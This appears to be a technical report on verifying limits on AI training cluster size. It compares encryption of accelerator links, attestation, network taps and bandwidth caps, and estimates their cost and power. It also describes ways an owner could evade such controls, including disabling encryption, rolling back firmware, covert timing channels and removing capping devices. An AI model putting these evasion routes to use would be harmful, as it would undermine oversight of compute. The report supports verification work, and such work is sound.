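| Generation | PCIe | NVLink | Largest group in one protected system |
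| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | Encrypted | Plaintext | 8 |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Encrypted | Encrypted | 8 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Encrypted | Encrypted | 72 |

The cipher hardware that O'Gara and colleagues hoped for exists, on the fastest links and in products that customers can buy. It does not yet cover the links between all the accelerators in a large cluster. The protected system that NVIDIA advertises is a rack. Beyond the rack, the network card encrypts the data, which is therefore protected only after it has left the accelerator. The ConnectX-9 card in Rubin systems supports IPsec, a long-established standard for encrypting network traffic, and PSP, a newer protocol for data centres.

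### How an accelerator proves its identity and gets its keys

NVIDIA's documents and the analysis by Gu and colleagues, who studied the H100, give roughly the following sequence:

1. At manufacture, NVIDIA burns a private signing key into the accelerator, where neither the host nor ordinary software can read it.
2. The operator turns on the confidential mode. The accelerator can store this setting in a small memory chip on its board, and the change takes effect at the next reset.
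3. As the accelerator starts, a protected processor inside it checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware. Firmware without a valid signature does not run.
4. The driver, which is the software in the customer's virtual machine that controls the accelerator, opens a session using SPDM, an industry protocol for identifying devices and exchanging keys. Driver and accelerator agree on a master secret and derive their session keys from it.
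5. The accelerator produces a signed report on its identity, firmware and configuration. A checking service compares the report with reference values from NVIDIA. This step is called attestation.
6. If the report passes, the driver marks the accelerator as ready and programs can run. The customer can now send in secrets, such as the key to an encrypted model.
7. When the driver shuts down, it destroys the session keys. A new session requires a reset that also erases the accelerator's memory.

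The last step, taken from NVIDIA's operations guide (2025), provides the fresh session key that a limit on cluster size needs after every restart.

In step 4 the two sides use a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which produces a shared secret without sending it. Suppose both start from the public numbers 5 and 23. The driver secretly picks 6, divides 5⁶ by 23 and sends the remainder, 8. The accelerator secretly picks 15, divides 5¹⁵ by 23 and sends the remainder, 19. The driver then divides 19⁶ by 23, and the accelerator divides 8¹⁵ by 23. Both get a remainder of 2, which is the shared secret. Real systems use numbers so large that an eavesdropper who sees the two messages cannot work out the secret.

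This protects a customer well but is a poor way to control one, because a verifier who observed the exchange would not learn the key and could not refuse it.

Asad and Grunseid describe an accelerator that releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds, whereas Nertney and Mandakolathur put the key exchange first. Either order is acceptable to a cloud customer, who sends no secrets until the check has passed. The order matters more for a limit on cluster size, because NVIDIA's puts the key exchange first, so session keys exist before any outsider has checked the machine. The driver, which the customer runs, then records whether the accelerator passed.

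These keys protect traffic between the accelerator and the host. The verifier would most need to control the NVLink keys, but Nertney and Mandakolathur do not explain how accelerators obtain them.

### What would have to change before an outsider could withhold keys

Today an owner could evade a limit without attacking the hardware, by leaving the encryption off. NVIDIA advertises on its product page, *Confidential AI Solutions*, that customers can secure a job with a few keystrokes, and turning the protection off is no harder. With it off, the accelerators communicate over NVLink at full speed without any key.

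Leaving the encryption on would not enforce a limit either. The virtual machine has all the privileges needed to configure the accelerator, and Gu and colleagues point out that anyone who takes over the virtual machine also defeats the accelerator's protection. Under a cluster limit, as with ccAI, the owner would control the virtual machine from the start.

An outside party could withhold keys only if the chip maker removed the unencrypted mode, or allowed it only at very low link speeds. The chip maker would also have to make the accelerator's firmware reject link keys that came without a permit signed by the verifier. The permit would list the cluster's members and an expiry date, and the firmware would check the signature with a public key that the owner cannot replace.

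A valid permit could still be out of date. Suppose the verifier approves accelerators 1 to 64 on Monday, and on Tuesday approves a new list in which accelerator 65 replaces accelerator 12. If Monday's permit still works, the owner can keep accelerator 12 in one cluster and use its replacement in another. To prevent this, each accelerator could generate a random number for every session and accept only a permit that contains it. A reset would then make all earlier permits useless. Before approving the new list, the verifier would also have to confirm that all the old members had reset.

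The session keys would have to be inaccessible to the driver. Petrie and Aarne's protocol for interlocks could achieve this. The accelerator's protected processor would act as the protocol's module, and the owner's software would only carry encrypted copies of the keys.

PCIe is harder to deal with because its encryption currently ends in the virtual machine, where the owner can read the data and forward it to any other rack. O'Gara and colleagues worried about this detour. The accelerator would have to treat its host as untrusted and limit how fast the two can exchange data. Data meant for other accelerators would need a layer of encryption that the host could not remove, and could then pass through the host or the network card at full speed. In its 2025 guide, NVIDIA listed direct transfers between accelerators and network cards among the features that its confidential modes did not support.

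Chip makers might be able to do much of this with new firmware. Blackwell and Rubin already have the cipher circuits, and they run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. But every earlier version also has a valid signature, so an owner could reinstall one that does not require permits. The new firmware would have to block this permanently. NVIDIA already counts rollback to older software among the attacks its design should resist. Only NVIDIA can say at present whether the existing chips have enough protected storage for the rest of the scheme, and whether their unencrypted mode can be permanently disabled.

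O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether anyone can adjust limits remotely after manufacture without creating a way around them, such as a forged instruction to raise the cap. Signed permits would stop a simple forgery, but the signing key would become a very valuable target. Delivering the permits should be easier. NVIDIA already supports attestation of Rubin racks without an outside connection, and a state that wanted to keep its data centres offline could likewise receive permits on a physical device.

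### Open standards for the same job

Accelerators from other companies use other links, and several industry groups have included encryption in the standards for those links. Like NVIDIA, these groups designed the encryption to protect data, and none of their standards provides for an outside body that could refuse a key.

PCIe has two complementary security features. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts packets with AES-GCM and detects changed or missing ones. It can encrypt each link separately, in which case a switch along the path decrypts and re-encrypts the data, or it can encrypt from end to end through the switch. A cluster limit would need the end-to-end form, since the switch belongs to the owner. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) lets a confidential virtual machine check a device, lock its configuration and then give it direct access to protected memory.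 Without TDISP, the driver and accelerator have to copy encrypted data through a shared area of ordinary memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that direct access is faster but requires support in the host processor as well as the accelerator.

In IDE, the party that opens the session sends the link keys to the device and then tells it to start using them, so a device that receives no keys has no encrypted link. That party is normally software on the host. If the device accepted instructions only from a verification module, the module could withhold the keys without any change to the packet format. The device would still have to refuse unencrypted traffic, which the standard permits.

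UALink is an open alternative to NVLink from a consortium that includes AMD, Google and Microsoft. It can join up to 1,024 accelerators, so a limit that exempted everything inside a scale-up domain would exempt a large cluster. The standard includes its own encryption, and suppliers already offer circuits for it. Secure-IC's *UALinkSec ENGINE*, a design that chip makers can build into an accelerator, encrypts and authenticates memory requests and replies with AES-GCM at up to 800 gigabits per second. A small company could therefore add link encryption without designing its own cipher. A UALink accelerator with as much bandwidth as Rubin has on NVLink would need 18 of these engines for its outgoing traffic.

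On the scale-out network, the Ultra Ethernet standard includes an optional security layer in its transport protocol, which delivers data between endpoints. Endpoints that work together form a secure domain and share a domain key, from which they derive the keys for individual senders. This is close to what a cluster limit needs, because a verifier could give the domain key to 256 endpoints and no others, provided that their owner could not extract it.

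But the endpoint is usually a network card, which receives the data over PCIe. Encrypting the data before it leaves the accelerator would require either IDE on the PCIe link or a network port on the accelerator itself. Intel's Gaudi 3 accelerator has built-in Ethernet ports, and a future chip of that kind could run the Ultra Ethernet cipher internally.

### What this position asks of the chip maker

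Only the chip maker can change what happens inside the package or sign the firmware that runs there. Each maker would have to make these changes to its own products, and researchers have so far produced few general solutions. In *SoK*, Wang, Huang and colleagues surveyed 51 designs for protected accelerators and found that 43 were for only one type of accelerator, 40 were for only one processor architecture, and only 12 had published source code.

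The H100s and H200s already in use are a further problem because they have no encrypted NVLink mode, and no permit scheme can add one if the circuits are missing. An agreement would have to handle these accelerators in some other way, perhaps with modules on their network cards, until they were too old to matter. For newer accelerators, the wait should be shorter than the 3.7 to 7.9 years that Petrie and Aarne estimate for security hardware built into new chips, because part of that hardware has already shipped.

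The cipher would also be part of a design that outsiders cannot inspect. Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct the workings of the H100's protection from patents, NVIDIA's talks and white papers, and the behaviour of its software. They modified the open-source parts of the driver to trace which components it contacted, and intercepted calls to the closed parts. They still could not establish which of two internal processors turns on the confidential mode and signs the attestation reports. NVIDIA had attributed these tasks to one processor in a talk and to the other in its patents.

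Gu and colleagues observe that a cloud customer has to trust both processors, so it makes no difference to the customer which one does the work. A rival state would not start with that trust, and publishing the link standard would not create it, because a chip can follow the standard exactly and still contain a hidden way to release its keys.

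## The case for watching or capping the links instead of encrypting them

Some researchers would leave the fastest links unencrypted. The verifier would instead either watch the traffic with network taps, which copy or fingerprint data for later checking, or cap how much data may pass between groups of accelerators.

The main attraction of watching or capping the links is that data centres could do it with the hardware they already have. A tap on a network cable works as well with H100s, which have no encrypted mode on NVLink, as with newer accelerators. A broken recorder only leaves a gap in the verifier's records, whereas a broken key system stops the cluster until somebody repairs it. Taps and caps are also simple devices that mostly fingerprint and count, so both sides have a better chance of inspecting them thoroughly.

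### How a tap produces evidence

Cankaya's research note *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, last updated in April 2026, gives the most detailed account of taps. The owner first declares what the accelerators are doing, including the code, data and models. On an optical link, a passive splitter then diverts some of the light, usually 5 or 10 percent, to the verifier's recorder, while the rest continues to its destination. The splitter is fused glass fibre with no electronics, so it adds practically no delay.

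The recorder logs the time of each message and computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single bit. It signs the hashes and sends them to the verifier, while the owner keeps the messages. Weeks later, the verifier can pick a hash and demand the message behind it. The owner cannot substitute a more innocent-looking message, because finding another message with the same hash is practically impossible.

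The message then goes to a separate verification cluster, which reruns the declared job and compares the results. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) outlines a similar arrangement, with narrow-purpose hardware in the owner's data centre and a second data centre that both sides have verified. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes rerunning the job on several different trusted systems, so that the result does not depend on any one of them.

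The owner will worry that the recorder is leaking secrets. Cankaya proposes letting the owner put a splitter on the cable between the recorder and the verifier. The owner can then read every bit that leaves and recompute the hashes to confirm that nothing else is being sent. The verifier can therefore use chips from its own suppliers, and nobody has to set up a chip factory that both sides trust. An encryption module cannot offer this assurance as easily, because a leaked key might never show up in its visible output.

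### Taps at the edge of the data centre

Taps are cheapest on the cables that leave the building. Cankaya estimates that 256 H100s answering questions at full capacity produce about 385,000 tokens (word fragments) per second. Each token takes about 250 bytes, most of it packaging around the text, so the 256 chips send 0.77 gigabits per second. At that rate, 200,000 accelerators would send around 600 gigabits per second.

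To be safe, Cankaya allows for a hundred times as much traffic. The taps would then need about 150 FPGAs at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each, for a total of $885,000. That is just under 0.01 percent of the $9.3 billion that xAI's Colossus 1 data centre cost. The estimate covers only parts, and guarding the building against hidden cables would cost extra.

Taps at the edge are meant to make a secret training run useless by keeping its results in the building, though they cannot count how many accelerators are working together inside. The owner might try to smuggle results out in the exact timing of messages or in spare fields of packet headers, so Cankaya prefers active taps here, which receive each message, rewrite its header and send it on at a controlled time. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026)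 describes a gateway that combines active and passive taps.

With such precautions, Cankaya guesses that the owner could still secretly send out about 100 bits per second. At that rate, leaking a trillion-parameter model of 2,000 gigabytes would take about 5,000 years. But Cankaya calls this leakage the most important unknown for taps at the edge, and nobody has measured it on real traffic. Someone could also carry the model out on a drive, so the verifier would need physical controls as well.

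An active tap keeps only part of the reliability advantage, because if it fails, the accelerators behind it lose contact with their users. Cankaya estimates that a group of 256 accelerators could earn $100,000 a day, so an outage could be expensive. Spare devices would reduce this risk.

### Sampling the traffic between racks

Taps inside the data centre give more direct evidence of a large cluster, because training spread over many racks has to send gradients between them. But the volume of traffic makes tapping difficult. In Cankaya's example, the links from one group of 256 H100s to other groups carry about 200 terabits per second, which is far too much to store.

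Cankaya would therefore put a splitter on every one of these links but record only one at a time. An optical switch would choose the link at random, so the owner could not predict which. Keeping 0.01 percent of the traffic produces about 20 gigabits per second, which one FPGA can process. The equipment would cost about $25,000, or 0.2 percent of the group's $12 million price.

These samples need different treatment from messages at the edge. Accelerators may add numbers in a different order when they repeat a job, which changes the rounding and so the whole hash. The recorder would probably have to store the sampled numbers, rather than a hash of them, so that the verification cluster could allow for small differences. The owner would label each transfer with its job, training step and layer so that the checkers wouldn't have to search an enormous calculation for the matching piece.

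Suppose the owner declares that two groups of 256 are doing separate jobs, but secretly uses both to train one trillion-parameter model. Each group sends the other a 2,000-gigabyte gradient at every step, so sampling 0.01 percent would capture around 200 megabytes per step in each direction. The owner could label the sampled data falsely, but rerunning the declared jobs would not reproduce it.

Cankaya's estimates for tapping the optical levels of the compute network range from about 0.2 to 1.5 percent of the data centre's cost. The higher figures apply where short links use an older type of fibre that leaves too little light for a splitter. Fitting suitable transceivers and fibre would cost about 1 percent as a retrofit, or 0.1 percent if the owner specified them when buying the cluster. Taps on the storage network, which would reveal what models and data the accelerators load, would add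 0.3 to 0.5 percent.

Even a splitter with no moving parts can interrupt work. Cankaya cites data from Meta showing that some links in a large fleet already receive much less light than others. A splitter that removed another tenth of the light would cause some of the weakest links to fail, and a brief failure can disrupt a training job. The supply of optical switches is another constraint. With one switch per 256 accelerators, a world stock equivalent to 100 million H100s would need about 390,000 switches, and manufacturers made around 10,000 in 2023. Cankaya expects taps at the edge to come first, storage taps within about a year, and taps between racks over several years.

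### Copper links inside the rack

Passive taps do not work on copper, which carries NVLink inside a rack. A piece of glass can split light, but an electrical signal at these speeds arrives so weak and distorted that a receiver has to reconstruct it before anyone can copy the data. Cankaya considers two ways around this.

One option is to modify the NVLink switch, where the data already exists in clean digital form. The switch would copy a sample of the data to a monitoring port without delaying the original. This takes little extra circuitry, but only the company that designs the switch can add it.

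The other way to tap a link is to insert a retimer, a chip that receives a weakened signal and sends out a fresh copy. Ordinary retimers do not expose their internal data, so their manufacturers would have to add an output for the tap. Each retimer would also delay the signal slightly. Cankaya expects either method to be expensive and to take at least a year before production could start.

Until then, the verifier could not directly observe traffic inside a 72-accelerator Rubin rack. Inspectors could still count the accelerators in each rack, so an agreement could limit the number of connected racks, just as it could with encryption on the network card. This works less well as racks grow. Cankaya thinks a planned 576-accelerator NVIDIA rack could train a model of today's frontier size without any outside link. Verifiers already can't observe traffic inside Google's TPU pods, which can exceed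 9,000 accelerators. Each pod consists of smaller blocks whose internal links are copper. The links between blocks are optical, but they send light both ways through the same fibre and have little signal power to spare for a splitter.

### A bandwidth cap as a rule

A bandwidth cap doesn't require anyone to interpret the traffic, whereas taps depend on the checkers eventually being able to read it. The device on the cable counts bytes and slows or blocks whatever exceeds the limit, and the owner can encrypt the data without affecting the count. The parties have to agree on where the boundary lies, how much data may cross it and over what period to count.

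Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, put the boundary between servers and propose a limit of 1 megabyte per second. They estimate that a group of 72 accelerators answering questions with a large model needs about 1.4 megabytes per second for its text, whereas training needs many thousands of times more. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* puts the boundary around a rack of 72 accelerators and allows 125 megabytes per second in each direction, because users may submit images, which could bring incoming traffic to 30 to 60 megabytes per second.

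The table sets these two proposals beside the example that the US government gave in its 2023 export rule.

| Group inside the boundary | Limit across it | Time to move 2,000 gigabytes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 256 accelerators | 1,000 MB/s | 33 minutes |
| One rack of 72 | 125 MB/s | 4.4 hours |
| One server | 1 MB/s | 23 days |

The 2,000 gigabytes could be one training step's gradient for a trillion-parameter model, or the model itself, which the owner has to load before it can answer questions. A strict cap would therefore hinder question answering, which it is supposed to permit.

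As remedies, Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest counting traffic over a longer period, allowing rare bursts, or having the owner first place the model on a server that the verifier trusts. That server would check the model and then send it to the accelerators at full speed. The trusted server looks safest for limiting cluster size, because some training methods also communicate in rare bursts and could use an exemption for bursts. Loading also needs high speed only into the accelerators, so the limit on outgoing traffic could stay in force throughout.

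The counting period matters for the same reason. Lucid Computing would average traffic over 60 seconds, which permits a burst of 7.5 gigabytes if the link is otherwise idle. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype reads each server's counters every 15 seconds and can miss a short burst, so it has a second alarm for totals above 2 gigabytes in an hour. The count would also have to include every link that crosses the boundary. The prototype covered the main network card and PCIe, but not the separate networks that operators use for maintenance. It ran on the owner's machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that an owner could trivially falsify its reports.

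Lucid Computing would put the limit in separate network devices. If the two sides do not trust each other's equipment, each could build its own device and they could connect the two in series. The lower limit then applies, and neither side can raise it alone.

This design also sends every user request through a router that picks a rack at random. Racks could not contact each other directly, and with 100 racks behind the router, a message meant for one of them would reach it only 1% of the time. An owner could defeat this by filling all the racks behind one router with the same part of a model, so auditors would have to reshuffle the racks from time to time.

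Lucid Computing estimates that a secret run under these rules would need at least 350 times as many accelerators or take at least 350 times as long. The figure applies to a model ten times larger than those the racks are built to serve, and it comes from an AI-generated analysis of an untested design. The cap would not limit the training of a model that fits in one rack.

Owners would lose flexibility under such a cap. Each rack could only answer requests, so web searches, code execution and most research would have to run elsewhere. A cap strict enough to stop forbidden training also stops permitted training, unless somebody has the authority to lift it.

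### What Amodo has built

In 2026, the engineering company Amodo Design built a prototype that limits the bandwidth of a server tray, the removable unit that holds a few accelerators in a rack. It uses DPUs, which are network cards with their own processors. Sarbakysh and Moskvin count its success as further evidence that caps are viable, but they report no measurements of its speed, accuracy or resistance to attack. The prototype is therefore evidence that engineers can put a limiter on a network card, but not much evidence about whether a determined owner could get past it. Like encryption on the network card, such a limiter would not affect NVLink.

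Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports detailed measurements for a different device, the recorder behind a tap. A server with a 32-core processor could hash a full 400-gigabit link as long as packets were 1,500 bytes or larger, but it fell behind with smaller packets. NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU reached only about 162 gigabits per second using its cipher circuits, because each packet had to pass through the card's memory twice. A limiter has less to do, since it can count packets without processing their contents.

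A full server on every cable would take up a great deal of space, and Amodo Design plans to try FPGAs next. Cankaya's cost estimates already assume that FPGAs will work. The choice of hash also needs care because the fastest methods in these tests, including the tag calculation from AES-GCM, require a secret key. The owner would need that key to recompute the hashes and check for leaks, but could also use it to construct a different message with the same tag. BLAKE3 needs no key but kept up only with packets of 9,000 bytes, though AI data centres use packets of that size heavily.

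Nobody has yet shown that these parts would survive a serious attack once installed. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project to install a traffic limiter and a programmable network card alongside two servers with eight H100s each. An independent team will try to defeat both devices and publish the results, including failures. Lucid Computing also cites a status review by Amodo that rates work on assuring that taps are installed correctly as "not on track".

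### Detection instead of prevention

A tap does not stop an accelerator from joining a cluster. If encryption limits the cluster to 64 accelerators, a 65th cannot read the packets it receives. On a tapped network, it can start work immediately, and the verifier finds out only when someone checks a sample against the owner's declarations. A cap does restrict traffic, but an owner who removes the capping device gets a working high-speed link without needing a key.

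Cankaya assumes an owner who wants to cheat while appearing to comply. Taps suit that case well, since one unexplained gradient could expose the whole run. They are much weaker against a government that has decided to leave the agreement openly. The other parties can then only respond to the warning, which is more useful the earlier it comes. A very large training run can finish in about a month, so checks every few days could leave time to react, while a quarterly audit might find the model already finished.

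## What encryption at terabit rates costs in bandwidth, silicon and power

A cipher has to process every byte that crosses the link, whereas a tap can sample traffic and a cap only has to count it. A cipher inside the accelerator would use about 1 percent of the chip's power, while a separate module for NVLink would use 5 to 7 percent, nearly all of it to receive the data and send it on again. The largest overhead measured on current hardware is lost training speed.

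### Petrie and Aarne's 3 percent

Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting NVLink would take 3 percent of an H100's computing power. They start from the number of operations per byte. AES with a 256-bit key puts each block through 14 rounds of four steps, which replace every byte using a table, shift the bytes, mix them, and combine them with part of the key. At one operation per byte for each step, that makes 56, which they round to 50. They add half as much again for the authentication tag, which brings the total to 75 operations per byte.

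The H100 would have to encrypt what it sends over NVLink and decrypt what it receives, so the full 900 gigabytes per second counts:

900 × 10⁹ bytes per second × 75 operations per byte = 6.75 × 10¹³ operations per second

Petrie and Aarne divide this by the H100's peak rate for 8-bit integer arithmetic, 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and get 3.4 percent. The same method gives 11 percent for encrypting all 3,000 gigabytes per second of traffic between the accelerator and its memory.

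Their line for PCIe shows the wrong input, the memory figure of 3,000 gigabytes per second. The result of 0.5 percent is right, because it fits the 128 gigabytes per second that they cite for PCIe elsewhere.

Petrie and Aarne offer this as an order-of-magnitude estimate, and their method can't give a more precise one. An H100 reaches 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second only when it multiplies large matrices on circuits built for that purpose. Those circuits cannot do the table lookups and bit flips that make up most of AES. Software encryption would have to run on the accelerator's general-purpose cores, where it would take much more than 3 percent of the chip. A dedicated cipher circuit should take less than 3 percent, because it fetches no instructions and stores few intermediate results.

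Encryption can greatly slow training when the link has no built-in cipher, as measurements on the H100 show. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on four H100s that encrypted everything they sent each other. Each training step took eight times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for the worst-affected model.

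The four accelerators summed their gradients in a ring, so each had to decrypt every chunk it received, add its own numbers and encrypt the sum for its neighbour. Larger models slowed down more because the training software split their gradients into more separate all-reduce operations. Normally an accelerator sends one layer's gradients while it computes the next layer's, but encryption made the transfers too slow to finish in that time. These slowdowns help explain why NVIDIA left the H100's NVLink unencrypted in its later Protected PCIe mode.

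### Counting cipher engines

A hardware designer would build AES as a pipeline, with a separate circuit for each of the 14 rounds, so that a new 128-bit block can enter on every clock cycle. At 1 gigahertz, one such engine processes a billion blocks a second, which is 128 gigabits or 16 gigabytes per second.

A Rubin accelerator sends 1,800 gigabytes per second over NVLink, so it would need 113 engines for its outgoing traffic. Incoming traffic would need about as many, because the receiver has to generate the same keystream as the sender, which brings the total for 3,600 gigabytes per second to 225 engines. A Blackwell accelerator has half the bandwidth and would need 113 in total.

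Each encryption engine is tiny. *Tessera* (2026), a design for protecting AI models on small devices, estimates that a fast AES-256 pipeline needs about 100,000 logic gates, which occupy 0.04 square millimetres in a 28-nanometre manufacturing process. At that size, 225 engines would take up 9 square millimetres, or about 1 percent of the largest chip that standard equipment can print (26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres). Accelerator makers use much newer processes, which would shrink the engines several times over. The gate count is projected from published circuit benchmarks, but it could be some way off without changing the conclusion.

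It also leaves out the circuits for the authentication tag. Calculating the tag looks like a bottleneck, because each block goes into a running total that the next block needs. Lee and colleagues blame this sequence for part of the slowdown on the H100. Hardware can avoid the wait by rearranging the sum. For four encrypted blocks *C*₁ to *C*₄ and the secret number *H*, the running total comes to

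*C*₁*H*⁴ + *C*₂*H*³ + *C*₃*H*² + *C*₄*H*

If the chip calculates the powers of *H* in advance, four multipliers can work on the four blocks at once. Petrie and Aarne allow 50% more area for the tag, which would bring the whole cipher for a Rubin accelerator to about 14 square millimetres in the old process.

*Tessera* puts the energy for AES at 0.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit, and adding the same allowance for the tag raises this to 0.75. An H100 moves 7.2 terabits per second over NVLink, counting both directions, so its cipher would draw 5.4 watts. That is 0.8 percent of the accelerator's 700-watt maximum, about a quarter of Petrie and Aarne's estimate. The cipher would draw 11 watts on Blackwell and 22 on Rubin.

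Secure-IC's 800-gigabit UALink engine has the throughput of just over six of these pipelines, and the fastest network cards also encrypt at 800 gigabits per second. The designer would not have to combine many engines into one large cipher, because the traffic is already divided among separate links. Blackwell's NVLink, for example, has 18 links that each carry 400 gigabits per second in each direction. Secure-IC does not publish its engine's area or power, so the estimates cannot be checked against a commercial product.

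The cipher also needs fast memory for keys. Under Petrie and Aarne's protocol, every sender has its own session key, and packets from different senders arrive mixed together. AES-256 expands each key into 240 bytes of round keys. In a rack of 72 accelerators, each would store the round keys for the 71 others at each of its 18 links, which would take about 300 kilobytes. With the 1,024 accelerators that UALink can connect, the same arrangement would take 4.4 megabytes per accelerator. This amount is manageable, but unlike the number of cipher engines, it grows with the size of the cluster.

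### Why a separate module uses more power

A separate module needs the same cipher and must also receive and retransmit every signal from the accelerator. The extra power is the bandwidth times the energy to move one bit across an electrical link times the number of links the module adds to the path.

Sending data over fast copper lanes takes several times as much energy as encrypting it. Part of the transmission energy goes into signal processing, which reconstructs the distorted signal. Blackwell's NVLink uses 224-gigabit-class lanes, which carry 200 gigabits of data per second plus error-correction bits. Bernadskiy, Carson and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics*, assume 5 picojoules per bit for sending and receiving together. They explain that few measurements exist at this speed, and that one published figure of 3 picojoules per bit leaves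 out the signal processing.

Kohli and Teissier (2026), in *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter*, also give 5 picojoules per bit for a copper link of up to a metre. Both groups argue for replacing copper with optics, and Bernadskiy and colleagues work for Lightmatter, which sells optical links, so neither group has much reason to make copper look efficient. But *EP47. 聯發科 212.5G SerDes 架構解析* (ytyuted, 2026), a technical analysis in Chinese, gives a similar figure of 5.3 picojoules per bit for a MediaTek copper transceiver made in a 4-nanometre process.

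The module would sit between a Blackwell accelerator and the NVLink switch. Outgoing data would cross two electrical links on the way to the switch, where it now crosses one, and so would incoming data on the way back. The accelerator sends 7.2 terabits per second and receives as much, so the added power is

14.4 × 10¹² bits per second × 5 × 10⁻¹² joules per bit × 1 added link = 72 watts

A module close to the accelerator could save some of this power because the signal would travel a shorter distance. Kohli and Teissier estimate 3.5 picojoules per bit to get from a processor to the edge of its circuit board, which would reduce the added power to 50 watts. A chiplet in the accelerator's package would save far more. Bernadskiy and colleagues estimate 0.5 picojoules per bit for a link between two pieces of silicon in one package, which would add only 7 watts.

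The table compares these placements for a Blackwell accelerator, which can draw up to 1,200 watts.

| Where the cipher sits | Power for the cipher | Power for added links | Share of 1,200 watts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inside the accelerator | 11 W | None | 0.9% |
| Chiplet in the same package | 11 W | 7 W | 1.5% |
| Separate chip on the board | 11 W | 50–72 W | 5–7% |
| Network card, for scale-out traffic only | 1 W | None | 0.1% |

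Encryption on the network card adds so little overhead partly because the card handles a ninth of the traffic, and partly because it already receives and resends everything that passes through it.

Even for the separate chip, electricity is a minor expense. Running 83 watts all year costs about $60 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, very little next to the price of an accelerator. Power and cooling inside the rack are more limited. With 72 accelerators, the added links alone would use up to 5.2 kilowatts of the rack's power budget, which Bernadskiy and colleagues put at 120 kilowatts. They report that NVIDIA decided against pluggable optics for NVLink in these racks because the optics would have used 20 kilowatts, about four times as much as the added links.

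The module would also be a large chip, mainly because of its transceivers. MediaTek's transceiver takes up 0.75 square millimetres per lane, according to ytyuted. A module for one Blackwell accelerator would need 36 transceivers facing the accelerator and 36 facing the switch, which would take up 54 square millimetres. The AES engines for the same traffic would fit in 4.5 square millimetres, even in the 28-nanometre process. Each transceiver is 0.33 millimetres wide, so a row of 36 would take up 12 millimetres of the chip's edge.

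Retimers already do part of this job. Converge Digest (2026) reports that Astera Labs has a retimer with 16 lanes at 200 gigabits per second each. One Blackwell accelerator would need three to five of them, depending on whether the 16 lanes count both directions. According to a press release on TechPowerUp, a Marvell retimer for PCIe typically draws 10 watts. Its 16 lanes can carry 2 terabits per second in both directions combined, so it uses 4.9 picojoules per bit. The assumption of 5 picojoules per bit therefore also agrees with a commercial product.

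An encrypting module has more to do than a retimer. It must correct transmission errors before it checks a tag, because one wrong bit makes the whole packet fail. In a test over an extremely poor connection, MediaTek's transceiver got 2.5 bits in a million wrong. At that rate, one 256-byte packet in 200 would contain an error. After correcting errors, the module would have to check or create the tags, then add new error-correction bits before sending. The figure of 5 picojoules does not cover all of that work.

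The calculation is less certain for Rubin. NVLink's sixth generation uses lanes of up to 400 gigabits per second, according to *Advanced 400G-SerDes Modulations and Equalizers for GPU Cluster in AI Era* (2026). If the energy per bit stayed at 5 picojoules, the added link would take 144 watts. The power may well be higher, since Gazettabyte reports that energy per bit rose when lanes went from 112 to 224 gigabits per second. But Bernadskiy and colleagues expect ordinary copper cables to reach only tens of centimetres at 448 gigabits per second. If future racks therefore need retimers, an encryption module could replace a retimer and would add little power beyond what the cipher uses.

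### Packet numbers and tags

Random nonces are already unsafe with large packets, and they become unsafe even sooner with small ones. NVIDIA does not publish NVLink's current packet format, so this estimate assumes that each packet carries 256 bytes. A Blackwell accelerator sending 900 gigabytes per second would then produce 3.5 billion packets a second and reach NIST's limit of 2³² messages per key in about 1.2 seconds.

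The chance that two random 96-bit nonces match after *n* messages is roughly *n*²/2⁹⁷, so the limit is conservative, with a chance of about one in nine billion. After a day of continuous sending under one key, however, it would be about 44 percent. Replacing the key every 1.2 seconds would avoid this, but every accelerator would have to distribute a new session key each time.

Numbering the packets in sequence instead adds almost no overhead. At 3.5 billion packets a second, a 64-bit counter runs for 166 years before repeating. The other 32 bits of the nonce can identify the link, so the 18 links of a Blackwell accelerator can share a key and count separately without ever using the same nonce.

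Authentication tags take up bandwidth however fast the cipher runs. A 16-byte tag on each packet uses 0.4 percent of the link with 4-kilobyte packets, 5.9 percent with 256-byte packets and 11.1 percent with 128-byte packets. Designers can reduce this loss by letting one tag cover several packets, as PCIe's IDE does, but the receiver then has to wait longer to verify the data.

### What Blackwell loses in practice

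Asad and Grunseid measured the performance lost with encrypted NVLink by running each job twice on the same B200 server with the same disks and software, once with both NVIDIA's confidential mode and the protected virtual machine and once with neither. They restarted the server between runs because an early test without restarts had shown a 16 percent loss for a job that really lost 2 percent.

The test of NVLink's raw speed used four of the accelerators. Encryption reduced that speed by about 11 or 12 percent when dedicated copying circuits moved the data, and by 18 percent when the accelerator's computing cores did. The lower figure is close to the loss that a tag on every 128 bytes would cause, but this may be a coincidence, since NVIDIA has not said how often NVLink sends a tag.

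Asad and Grunseid report that encryption slows each of two collective operations by about 10 percent, but the speeds in the same table imply larger losses. All-reduce falls from 185 gigabytes per second to 156, a loss of 16 percent. The operation in which every accelerator sends different data to every other falls from 149 to 130, a loss of 13 percent. The higher percentages are safer to use unless the printed speeds are wrong.

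Training used all eight accelerators:

| Model and method | Time per step, encryption off | Encryption on | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit numbers | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 43 billion parameters, with experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |
| 41 billion parameters, 8-bit numbers | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |

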